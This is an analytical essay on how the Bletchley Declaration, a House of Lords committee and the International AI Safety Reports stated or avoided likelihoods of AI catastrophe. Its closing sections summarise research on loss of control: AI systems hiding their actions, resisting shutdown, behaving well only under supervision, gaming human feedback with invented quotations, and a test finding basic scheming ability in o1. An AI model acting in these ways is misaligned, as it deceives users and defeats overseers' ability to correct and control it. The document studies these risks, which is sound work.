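Neither Clifford nor the official summaries explain why the Declaration doesn't say how likely catastrophe is. The main reason is probably that saying catastrophe is possible is compatible with almost any estimate of its likelihood. Governments that put the chance at one in a million and at one in five could both honestly sign "there is potential". A word such as "unlikely" would have required at least one of them to compromise.

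To state a likelihood, the delegations would also have had to agree on a defined event, a deadline and a common scale, because the probability yardstick is a British convention. Clifford worked on the summit for only ten weeks before a short handover. A government that has called a catastrophe likely will also face questions about why it isn't legislating, but it can reasonably say it is looking into the matter if it has only called the catastrophe possible.

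Clifford's recollections fit this account. He said the organisers had expected the part of the summit that included everyone to be "thin", and he called the Declaration "very thin stuff". He thought it worthwhile because it put some shared language in writing while China felt behind in AI and was willing to talk, and he doubted that even this much would have been possible six months later. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", and delegations that disagreed on priorities would have struggled to agree on probabilities.

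However, the explanation may simply be that the hosts had published no estimate of their own. There is no sign that any other delegation offered one.

Statements that did not need everyone's signature were less guarded. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains notes from the first day's roundtables, which Britain published as chair, not as government policy. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. According to its notes, current models "do not present an existential risk", it was unclear whether systems that would substantially evade human control could ever be built, and there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. The last point repeats the Government Office for Science almost word for word, including the condition that the AI be "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The claim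 that an existential threat could not be ruled out was therefore made at Bletchley, but it was not in the text that governments signed. The notes even mention a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development.

In two other sets of notes, participants called it "very likely" that models will become more capable and continue to surprise people, but neither set includes a likelihood for catastrophe.

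### Breakthrough or evasion

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, called the Declaration a breakthrough. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Hogarth wrote that it had been controversial to say that AI's capabilities could be outstripping its safety, and that 28 countries and the EU now agreed that AI "poses significant risks". But the quoted phrase comes from the passage on daily life, and the signatories had not said that capabilities were outstripping safety. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) also made the text sound stronger than it was. He listed dangers from bias to "losing control of AI completely", then described the Declaration as the first international statement about "the nature of all those risks".

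The Science Media Centre NZ's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023) exaggerated the wording further, saying the signatories had agreed that AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The governments never wrote "to humanity", and adding it turns a harm of unstated size into something close to extinction.

Some defended the Declaration more cautiously. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told the Science Media Centre that it showed an international consensus on the potential for catastrophic harm, but that the test would be cooperation on concrete measures. Meyer (2023) gave a similar verdict in the title *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*. Some later evidence suggests that the summit had an influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found growing concern about catastrophic risk in China's AI community after Bletchley, and repeated praise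 for the summit from Chinese leaders. The praise doesn't show that the Declaration caused the concern, since AI was also advancing quickly over the same months.

People who feared extinction were less satisfied. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, complained that the Declaration neglected existential risk: "Catastrophic is not as good as existential or extinction but will have to do." He still counted the summit a success and said he would have been thrilled six months earlier to get this far. The campaign group Control AI was harsher about the omission, and criticised Sunak for leaving extinction out of his closing remarks as well. Chace was more forgiving in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety deserves two and a half cheers*, writing that the text "tiptoes right up to the edge" of the missing word.

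If the declaration had named extinction, it would have shown how bad an outcome the governments had in mind, but not how probable they thought it was, because "AI could cause human extinction" also states only a possibility. The organisers' best answer to these critics is Clifford's point that a text for everyone had to say little. Sunak gave another answer when a reporter asked when people should start losing sleep over existential risk. According to Mowshowitz, he replied that experts disagreed about the risk and that governments should act despite the uncertainty.

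The Declaration's wording was loose enough that two professors read it in opposite ways. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed a shift away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought it focused more on distant risks from artificial general intelligence than on urgent problems such as deepfakes in elections. The text does not mention extinction or artificial general intelligence.

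### The objection about present harms

Cohn's complaint was a mild form of the main objection to the summit, which critics had raised before it began. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress, sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the signatories' complaint that the event was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by companies that now wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that algorithms were already getting people fired and unfairly profiling them for loans.

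The letter argues that attention to hypothetical disasters takes ministers' time away from actual victims. It also makes an argument about motive. In City AM's *AI*, Lewis Liu, founder of the software company Eigen Technologies, applied that second argument to the Declaration's sentence on catastrophe, saying that such "doom mongering" echoed OpenAI and its peers. He said startups feared that large companies would use the issue to stifle open-source AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, also objected to the summit's emphasis on existential risk, but blamed campaign groups with funding from the crypto exchange FTX and from Elon Musk.

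The argument about motive doesn't show that the danger is unreal, since a company can profit from a true warning, and Liu also had a commercial interest. The Declaration gave the companies little to welcome except the absence of binding rules, since it assigned them special responsibility.

Kamala Harris, then vice-president of the US, which had signed the declaration, made the argument about attention in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that people called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "existential" because they could endanger humanity's existence. She suggested that harms to individuals were existential for them too, and described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes,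 and a young father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

None of Harris's three examples would count as existential under the Government Office for Science's definition, which requires extinction or societal collapse. They were persuasive because such harms were already happening, so nobody needed to estimate whether they would. Harris said the larger threats demanded global action "without question", and she did not argue that catastrophe was improbable. The New York Times headline, as given in her office's press round-up *ICYMI*, mentioned only the present harms: "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". The notes from the roundtable on AI in society use "existential" in much the same way, calling the societal risks of known systems "an existential threat to democracy".

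The organisers defended both the summit's subject and its guest list. The government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had explained that the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control because these dangers were particular to frontier AI. Clifford said the venue had room for only about 100 people, as Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported, but this does not explain why so few of the guests were trade unionists. Hogarth wrote of societal harms and catastrophic risks that "we care about both", and said his team had run parallel sessions on them.

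The UK government's summary as chair contains the broadest reply, though it doesn't mention Harris or the letter. Participants noted that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive", and called for the same energy and urgency on both. The two are logically compatible, and some measures, such as better testing, would help with both. But a two-day meeting has limited time and seats, and Michael Frank noted in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that most of the civil-society groups in town had gathered at the British Library because they were not on the Bletchley guest list. How much time ministers should give to a possible catastrophe rather than to existing harms depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, and the signatories had offered no view on that.

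## The House of Lords committee that stated likelihoods, 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. The report gave the kind of likelihoods that ministers had left out. The committee judged that an AI catastrophe was "not likely within three years". It considered an existential disaster almost certain not to happen in that time, and highly likely not to happen within ten years.

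In July 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began studying how large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would develop over the next three years. Its thirteen members sit in the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, and Baroness Stowell, a Conservative, chaired them. They took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of computer science, advised them. The committee gave the likelihoods as its own, so they count as official estimates from Parliament, but they do not commit the government.

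Committee members thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety, and was neglecting commercial opportunities and more immediate dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation. This was hard to argue without some view of how probable the high-stakes dangers were.

### Catastrophe within three years

The committee took its scale of harm from the National Risk Register, whose top impact band begins at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in losses. The committee also reported that terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, and that the WannaCry cyber attack of 2017, which hit 30% of NHS trusts, cost £92 million. A catastrophe on the register's scale would therefore kill over ten times as many people as terrorists did in those eighteen years, or cost over a hundred times as much as WannaCry.

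The committee worded its threshold for a catastrophe in three ways. In the body of the report, a catastrophe might involve over 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" more than £10 billion in damage. In the summary, the threshold is more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. In the formal conclusion, it is thousands of UK deaths and the same amount of damage. An AI failure that stopped bank payments for a week and cost £30 billion, but killed nobody, would be a catastrophe under the first wording but not the other two.

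The likelihood the committee stated changes with the threshold. For the broad version, it wrote that most of its evidence suggested such events were "less likely" within three years, presumably less likely than the smaller harms it had just described. It used "not likely" only with the stricter versions, so it is unclear whether it thought a purely financial disaster was improbable too.

The committee described three ways in which a catastrophe might happen:

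- **Biological or chemical attack:** A model helps terrorists or a hostile state to make and release a dangerous agent. Researchers had already found that models could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers who were unlikely to raise the alarm.
- **Destructive cyber weapons:** More advanced models become part of systems that can improve themselves, copy themselves to some degree and carry out sophisticated attacks with little supervision.
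- **Infrastructure failure:** Companies connect models to water, gas or electricity networks, and a model suddenly fails. Engineers struggle to repair it because nobody can fully trace how it works.

The committee also said that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities to make a biological weapon, and that research suggested no model could yet do what the cyber scenario required. It did not estimate the likelihood of each scenario separately.

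The committee cited less support for its overall judgement than the phrase "the majority of our evidence" suggests. It cited written submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government's science department, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The three companies had a commercial interest in how lawmakers saw the risk. It also cited oral evidence from two computer scientists, Phil Blunsom and Stuart Russell, but neither gave a three-year likelihood in the passage it cited.

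"Not likely" isn't on the probability yardstick. If the committee meant "unlikely", the chance would be 25–35% on that scale. A risk with that likelihood and a catastrophic impact would be in or next to the highest-risk corner of the National Risk Register's chart. If the committee meant only that the event was not "likely", the chance could be anything below 55%. But it saw "no cause for panic", so it must have meant a much smaller figure.

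### The ten-year claim and the yardstick

The committee treated existential risk as a separate category, which its summary describes as a global threat to human life. For comparison, it cited estimates of 2–5 billion deaths from an uncontrolled nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion from a biological disaster that caused extinction. It then gave three likelihoods, and the right-hand column shows what each would mean if the committee had used the yardstick.

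| The committee's phrase | Period | Implied chance of an existential disaster |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" not to occur | three years | above 0 to 5% |
| "highly likely" not to occur | ten years | 10–20% |
| "remote chance" | none given | above 0 to 5% |

The second and third rows contradict each other. "Highly likely" means 80–90%, so if a disaster is highly likely not to happen within ten years, there is a 10–20% chance that it will. A "remote chance" means 5% at most. The committee set no deadline for the remote chance, which makes the conflict worse, because the chance that something ever happens can't be lower than the chance that it happens in the next decade.

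The first two rows are compatible. If the danger were the same every year, a 10–20% chance over ten years would be about 1–2% a year and about 3–6.5% over three years, which overlaps with the 5% or less that "almost certain" leaves open. "Remote chance" therefore doesn't fit, although the committee uses it in the same sentence as the other two.

The committee probably wasn't using the intelligence scale. It never said that it was, and it borrowed only the register's bands for impact. It called its own categories "approximate only" and said it had not tried to reproduce the government's full risk assessment. When it called the register's framework "a helpful yardstick", it was talking about deaths, casualties and losses. However, all three phrases in the table belong to the intelligence scale, and the committee repeatedly cited the government's Annex B of October 2023, which uses that scale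 throughout. Someone who had just read Annex B could easily have assumed that the committee was using the same scale.

The sentence makes sense in ordinary English. The committee thought the danger was small, and was nearly sure it would not arise within three years but a little less sure about ten. The yardstick would have blurred that difference, because chances of 1% and 4% both count as "remote" on it. It would therefore be wrong to say that the House of Lords put the chance of an existential disaster at 10–20%, or at 5% or less.

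The committee sounded more confident in the parts of the report that people were most likely to read. In its reasoning, the committee wrote that it "seems highly likely" that no existential disaster will occur within the decade, and mentioned the remote chance that one might. The formal conclusion omits "seems" and the remote chance. The summary gives no likelihood for existential risk and calls concerns about it "exaggerated". UK Parliament's web page *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* says "A robot apocalypse is not likely". In a statement quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*, Stowell warned against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks".

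### What the witnesses had said

Blunsom and Russell gave evidence together on 19 September 2023. In the transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), both were more guarded than the committee was in its conclusion.

Blunsom is an Oxford professor and was then also chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells language models. The committee quoted him as saying that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". His full statement was that he saw no existential risk strong enough to need a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation and climate change. That judgement is more about priorities than probability. It also covered only language models and gave no dates, and developers might build something quite different over ten years.

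Russell, a professor at Berkeley, largely agreed with him about the language models of the time. He called them "a piece of the puzzle" of superintelligence, and said the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo could look 60 to 80 moves ahead. But for a robot that sends its motors a command every thousandth of a second, 80 steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People plan at a high level, for example by deciding to attend a committee meeting, and fill in the movements later. Russell said nobody really knew how to get machines to do the same, although many groups were working on it and making rapid progress.

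The committee quoted Russell as saying that he would not say with any certainty that this would take more than 20 years. It left out his previous sentence, in which he said that some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. Russell was more cautious than those colleagues, so the committee didn't misrepresent his view. But a reader deciding whether to believe a ten-year claim would want to know about the five-year estimate.

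Russell also described a disaster that would not require superintelligence. AI systems talk to hundreds of millions of people, he said, and might gradually make western countries and China more hostile to each other until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths replied that this had "frightened the life out of me". If Russell was right, the 2023 models' poor planning was only partly reassuring, because this kind of disaster didn't require AI that could plan well.

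A week earlier Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the computing power available to a given model had grown 100-million-fold in ten years. He said members should assume it might grow by up to a million-fold again in the next ten, which would yield "some pretty breathtaking capabilities". More computing power doesn't necessarily mean more danger, but his forecast covered the same decade as the committee's claim. The committee's passage on existential risk does not mention his forecast.

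Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, gave the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with a confident estimate. In November 2023 she told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that warning indicators for catastrophic AI risks could not exist yet, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of how the world would get from its present state to a catastrophe. By contrast, she could describe in detail what would have to happen for the case of swine flu found the day before to become a pandemic. She compared testing AI models with testing medicines, and said that scientists did not yet have even the equivalent of a test-tube experiment. She said opinions on the risks varied so widely partly because "there is not that much evidence".

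On catastrophic risk, the committee called the lack of warning indicators an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, to publish an assessment of the routes to catastrophe as an immediate priority. The same blind spot weakens what the committee said about existential risk, because it is difficult to tell how far away a disaster is if nobody can describe the route to it. A sceptic could reply that nobody can describe the route because there isn't one. McLean's evidence is compatible with both views, so it justifies low confidence in any estimate, high or low.

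### Does the evidence support ten years?

The three-year judgement is reasonably well founded. Witnesses with views as different as Blunsom's and Russell's saw little existential danger in the models of 2023. For an existential catastrophe to happen within three years, developers would have had to add the abilities those models lacked, other people would have had to give the new systems power over something vital, and everyone would have had to lose control of them. The period ends in February 2027. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for the judgement, because humanity would probably have survived even if the committee had been far too optimistic.

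The ten-year judgement rests on much less evidence. Members had set out to look three years ahead, and when Baroness Harding asked the panel for specific dangers, she asked about the next one to three years. Nobody the committee cited on existential risk gave a ten-year likelihood for it. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said the capabilities of the time were "meaningfully different" from those that an existential disaster would require, but that is little evidence about 2034. A Microsoft policy director expected AI safety to mature, but Microsoft sells AI and has a commercial interest in that view.

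The only number came from surveys that the committee found in the government's discussion paper, in which respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. If, for illustration, such an AI had a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster within the decade, the chance of a disaster by this route would be 2%, which counts as "remote" on the yardstick. Someone who gave more weight to Hogarth's forecast and to Russell's impatient colleagues might put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 50%, and the chance that an existential disaster would soon follow at 30%. The combined chance would then be 15%, which is what "highly likely not" leaves open on the yardstick. The committee's two conflicting phrases happen to match these two results, and the committee could not tell from the evidence it had heard which was closer to the truth.

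"Highly likely, with low confidence" would have been fairer. Intelligence analysts attach a confidence rating for this purpose, and the committee gave none. In its defence, ministers had to divide their time and money, and a rough judgement from people who had listened to 41 witnesses was more useful for that than another statement that nobody could rule anything out. Unlike most people who write about AI catastrophe, the committee also set a deadline.

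Even a correct low estimate would not show that concerns were exaggerated. Russell told the committee that nuclear regulators ask a company to show that its design would fail no more than about once in 10 million years. A 5% chance over ten years, the top of the "remote" range, would be 50,000 times that rate, and the harm would be far worse than that of one reactor accident. The committee accepted that the government has a duty to monitor every eventuality. But whether existential risk deserved less attention depended on its likelihood, how much harm it could cause and how easily anyone could reduce it.

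### The government's reply

Donelan (2024), the science secretary, sent Stowell the government's reply on 17 April. Parliament lists the reply, *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (UK Government, 2024), as published on 2 May. The government neither accepted nor disputed the committee's likelihoods and offered none of its own.

The government paper opens by reprinting the recommendations from the committee's summary, including the sentence that catastrophic risks are "not likely within three years but cannot be ruled out". Someone searching the paper for a government estimate could easily mistake the committee's estimate for one. In its own section on risk, the government defined catastrophic risks as ones that "could lead to widespread and extreme impacts" if nobody mitigated them. That definition has no threshold in deaths or money, so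 it would be hard to attach a likelihood to it.

The committee and the government also drew different conclusions from the same uncertainty. Because nobody could rule out a catastrophe, the committee wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest and most powerful models, and called it naïve to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. Donelan agreed that every country would eventually need to legislate, but repeated that the government would not "rush to regulate" before it fully understood the risks and how well the remedies would work. On warning indicators, the government described the AI Safety Institute's plans to test models but did not promise the published assessment the committee had requested.

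In the letters that followed, neither side asked whether the ten-year estimate was sound. Stowell (2024) wrote on 2 May that the reply showed more common ground than ministers' first comment to the media, in which they had said they did "not accept" the committee's findings. She called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and asked for stronger safeguards against the influence of large technology companies. UK Parliament's announcement, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, also led with copyright and competition. Donelan answered on 16 May without mentioning likelihoods.

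### The debate of 21 November 2024

By the time peers debated the report, Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. Stowell said that the committee's overall assessment still looked sound and that generative AI would not bring about "societal collapse, as some of the gloomiest commentators suggest" (House of Lords debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). She set no time limit on that prediction, although her committee had been prepared to look only ten years ahead. She also repeated the call for better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failures, and considered this more important now that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. But she thought the greatest danger was that the UK would fail to seize the opportunities.

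Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that an AI catastrophe was "not an imminent risk" but thought it still needed a regulatory response, as in medicine and defence. His position is consistent, because laws take years to write and a government that waits until a danger is imminent may act too late. He also said that AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity", which is a claim about possibility, and that world leaders had recognised this. Rishi Sunak had endorsed a warning to that effect, but the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not mention extinction in it.

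Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, quoted the finding on missing warning indicators to the House of Lords and said he was not reassured. Lord Vallance, McLean's predecessor as chief scientific adviser and now the science minister, replied that the government would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most advanced models. This was a firmer promise than Donelan's, and it came without any new official estimate of the danger.

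### The missing score for AI

The committee found it hard to judge how serious AI risks were because there was no publicly agreed way to assess them. It asked the government to publish an AI risk register, preferably one aligned with the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The register would have been an obvious place for the government to state likelihoods.

Officials had already promised to publish one. In November 2023, Lizzie Greenhalgh, the deputy director for AI regulation, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it would appear about a year after the government's March 2023 white paper on AI. The Central AI Risk Function, a team in the science department that included economists, lawyers, former regulators and AI forecasters, was responsible for the work. Greenhalgh could not tell the committee the team's budget. Viscount Camrose, the minister beside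 her, had just said that the AI Safety Institute had £400 million.

McLean told members the same afternoon that a risk register for language models was already public. She described it as a list of what could go wrong and how bad it would be, with "some vague sense" of how likely each item was. She probably meant Annex B, since she said it was published with the discussion paper and her own office's paper. Annex B has no grade for extinction or loss of control, so it could not have supplied the figures the committee was missing.

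Donelan replied in April 2024, after the twelve months had passed. She wrote that the Central AI Risk Function was "developing and running" a register of both catastrophic and immediate risks, and working with the Cabinet Office to keep it consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment. The committee had asked for that consistency, and Stowell said in the November debate that she was pleased to see some of its suggestions on the register taken forward. But Donelan did not repeat the promise to publish. Neither Parliament nor the public could examine any estimates in the register of how likely an AI catastrophe was.

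The National Risk Register didn't supply them either. It scores only acute risks, and the government classed AI as a chronic risk in 2023. The government analysed chronic risks separately in 2025 and had not reclassified AI by July 2026. The Lords committee had noted that AI might be both chronic and acute. This seems right, because lost jobs and slowly growing dependence on AI are chronic risks, while all three of the committee's catastrophe scenarios are sudden events for which planners could write a reasonable worst case.

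AI may also change the likelihood of events that the register does score, such as terrorist attacks and blackouts. But the published scores don't show how much is due to AI, and loss of control doesn't obviously fit any of those events.

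## The international scientific reports, May 2024 and January 2025

At Bletchley Park, governments also agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI and its dangers. Independent experts produced it as an interim report in May 2024 and a full report in January 2025. In both, they wrote that experts disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI, and sorted the opinions into three groups. They did not say how many experts held each opinion or give an overall estimate of their own.

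### Who wrote the reports

The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who had commented on its discussion paper, to chair the work, and the AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors, and the full version, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96. Both cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, but focus on the most advanced systems, which are close to what the UK had called frontier AI.

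A writing group drawn mostly from universities and research institutes drafted the text, and an advisory panel then reviewed it. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated a member of the panel, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, joined for the full report. The nominees included officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, and scientists, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Britain's first nominee was Angela McLean, who had told the Lords committee six months earlier that nobody could describe the route to an AI catastrophe in engineering terms.

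The panel helped set the scope of the interim report and later saw a near-final draft. Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus among its members, and anyone who still disagreed could have the disagreement printed. The chair decided any point on which the panel could not agree, under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). A government that nominated a panel member had therefore not approved the text, and both versions carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of any government that supported the work.

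The disclaimer also excludes the views of the chair, although Bengio had "ultimate responsibility" for the contents. The exclusion is understandable because British officials had named him in 2023 as an example of an expert worried about losing control of AI, and governments that were less worried would have had little use for a summary of his own opinions. The clearest exceptions are the signed notes and forewords, where he writes in the first person.

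According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is true in the sense that neither could order a change, but companies could still influence the full report through reviewers' comments. The writers had excluded company comments from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. For the full report, they took comments from reviewers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, among others, and the government's page says they included feedback "where needed".

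When the UK government announced the panel, it said the guiding principles drew on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC ties words such as "likely" to ranges of percentages. Bengio's contributors did not adopt such a scale, so their words for likelihood have only their everyday meanings.

### The wording on loss of control

The interim report from Bengio's team listed loss of control, mass unemployment, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as risks that "could emerge", and added that their likelihood "is debated among researchers". Its chapter on loss of control called the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious". It reported that some experts thought such scenarios implausible, others thought them likely, and some thought them unlikely but severe enough to deserve consideration.

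The writers also explained that experts often disagreed because they had different expectations about what society would do to limit the risks, how well that would work and how fast AI would advance. Two researchers could therefore agree about the technology and still give very different likelihoods, because one expected strict safety rules and the other didn't. A low estimate isn't always a reason to skip precautions, since it may assume that people will take them.

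The three groups reappeared in the full report eight months later, but several details had changed.

| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | Full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What loss of control means | society can "no longer meaningfully constrain" some AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control", with no clear path to regaining it |
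| The middle opinion | "low-likelihood" | "modest-likelihood" |
| Period | none given | "within the next several years", in the summary |
| The 2023 statement on extinction | its signatories did not explicitly refer to loss of control | loss of control was among the concerns that led them to sign |

The change from "low" to "modest" is not clear evidence that the estimated danger rose. Bengio's team did not explain the change, define either word, or cite a survey showing that opinion had shifted. An editor may have wanted a better word for a middle position. Still, "modest" sounds a little higher than "low". The new version also applies to a limited period, whereas the old one might have covered all of the future, and a 5% chance within several years is more alarming than a 5% chance at any time.

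The two reports also define loss of control differently. If a dictator used obedient AI agents that nobody else could restrain, that would count as loss of control under the May 2024 definition but not under the January 2025 one, because the dictator would still control the agents.

### What "some" leaves out

In the full report, Bengio's team wrote that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" and described each of the three groups as "some". In a hypothetical calculation with two panels of 100 experts, everyone who calls it implausible puts the chance at 0.1%, everyone who calls it a modest likelihood says 5%, and everyone who calls it likely says 60%.

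| Opinion | Chance assumed | Experts on panel A | Experts on panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 0.1% | 90 | 5 |
| Modest likelihood but severe | 5% | 8 | 25 |
| Likely | 60% | 2 | 70 |
| **Average estimate** | | **1.7%** | **43%** |
| **Median estimate** | | **0.1%** | **60%** |

The sentence in the report is true both of panel A, where nearly everyone dismisses the danger, and of panel B, where a large majority expects it to happen. If the period were five years, the average estimate on panel A would score 3 out of 5 for likelihood in the National Risk Register, and the average on panel B would score 5. A minister who heard only that experts disagreed could not tell which panel was advising the government.

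The shares would leave the minister much better informed, but they would not settle everything. On panel A, the two most worried experts account for 1.2 of the average's 1.7 percentage points, so how far the average can be trusted depends heavily on whether those two know something the other 98 don't.

The three groups also divide opinion awkwardly. The first two concern only likelihood, while the third combines a likelihood with a recommendation to give the risk attention. An expert who put the chance at 5% and thought governments should spend their time on something else would not fit any of the groups. It is also unclear where to put someone who thought loss of control implausible before 2030 but likely by 2050.

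The writers had reasons not to count how many experts held each view. They would have had to decide who was an expert and ask everybody the same question, and earlier surveys of AI forecasts had problems with both. In the interim report, Bengio's team warned that scientists' opinions "cannot replace" research on the risk. They could have polled their own contributors, but governments had chosen about a third of them, so the result might have looked like a diplomatic vote. Writing "some" experts was at least safer than writing "many", as British officials had done in October 2023 with little evidence.

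### How people might lose control

The full report explains the mechanism in more detail than the official papers of 2023. It distinguishes much the same two routes as the UK discussion paper, and calls them passive and active loss of control. On the passive route, where people hand over important decisions, the report adds that AI systems may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to supervise properly, or that people may stop checking because they trust the results. Researchers have often seen people rely complacently on automated recommendations, which is good evidence for part of this. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company or government that insists on checking everything may fall behind its rivals.

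In active loss of control, AI systems might hide what they are doing or make themselves hard to shut down. Most of the chapter covers this route, which researchers had studied far more than the passive one. In the body of the report, the three groups of experts disagree specifically about active loss of control. The summary leaves out the word "active", so its readers could think the experts had also judged the passive route.

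Active loss of control requires two things. First, AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine control. The report listed ten candidates that other researchers had proposed, including deception, persuasion, hacking, the ability to copy themselves, and awareness of their own situation. Nobody knew which combination would be enough. That would also depend on the setting. A system with access to a power grid could do more with the same abilities than one without it, and better safeguards would raise the level of ability required.

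Second, some systems must use those capabilities against people. They might do so because a person tells them to. The report noted that a founding figure in machine learning had argued that people should not resist being succeeded by AI, but it found little evidence about how many people would act on such a view.

The other reason is misalignment, which here means that a system tends to act against the intentions of both its developers and its users. The writers described two main ways in which training can cause it:

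- **Goal misspecification:** The feedback in training rewards the wrong thing. In one study, people had limited time to rate an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but increasingly false, with invented quotations that the raters took for real ones.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** The feedback is correct, but the system draws the wrong lesson from it. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old location.

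The second problem could become more serious in a system that can tell when people are watching. The report compared it to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only while its owner is home. An AI system might likewise learn to behave well only under supervision, and ordinary tests would then miss the problem. The report called this a theoretical possibility for sufficiently capable systems and said experiments had not yet shown how likely it was.

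Some researchers had also supported the worry with mathematical models in which a capable system with almost any goal does better if nobody can interfere with it. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. But some of the main models assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. Developers try to make some lessons much more likely than others, so the mathematics shows why a badly trained system could be dangerous, but not how often training will go that badly.

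The evidence on whether misalignment would get better or worse was mixed. People find it harder to judge an AI system's work as its tasks become more complex, and more capable systems are sometimes better at exploiting mistakes in human feedback. But this feedback had already made some kinds of bad behaviour much rarer, and AI systems could help people give better feedback.

Even a loss of control might not be a catastrophe, according to the report, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without causing the internet to collapse. Some experts thought the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, but researchers had described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

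### The writers' own judgement

Bengio's team were much firmer about the systems of late 2024, writing that existing AI was "not capable of undermining human control" and that experts agreed on this. The relevant abilities had grown modestly since May. An outside organisation had tested o1, then OpenAI's newest system, and found that it had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight.

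The report made a conditional judgement about the following several years. If AI progressed extremely rapidly, it was "impossible to rule out" that systems would gain the capabilities needed for loss of control. If progress was slower, this was "unlikely". This judgement is the closest the report came to an official estimate of the danger, but it covers only whether AI systems will have the capabilities, not whether they will use them. It also depends on the speed of progress, which the report said could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

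The overall chance of the dangerous capabilities arriving depends heavily on the missing likelihood for rapid progress. Suppose they had a 50% chance of arriving if progress was extremely rapid and a 5% chance otherwise. Their overall chance would be 14% if extremely rapid progress had a 20% chance, and 32% if it had a 60% chance. PHIA advises British intelligence analysts against conditional judgements of this kind.

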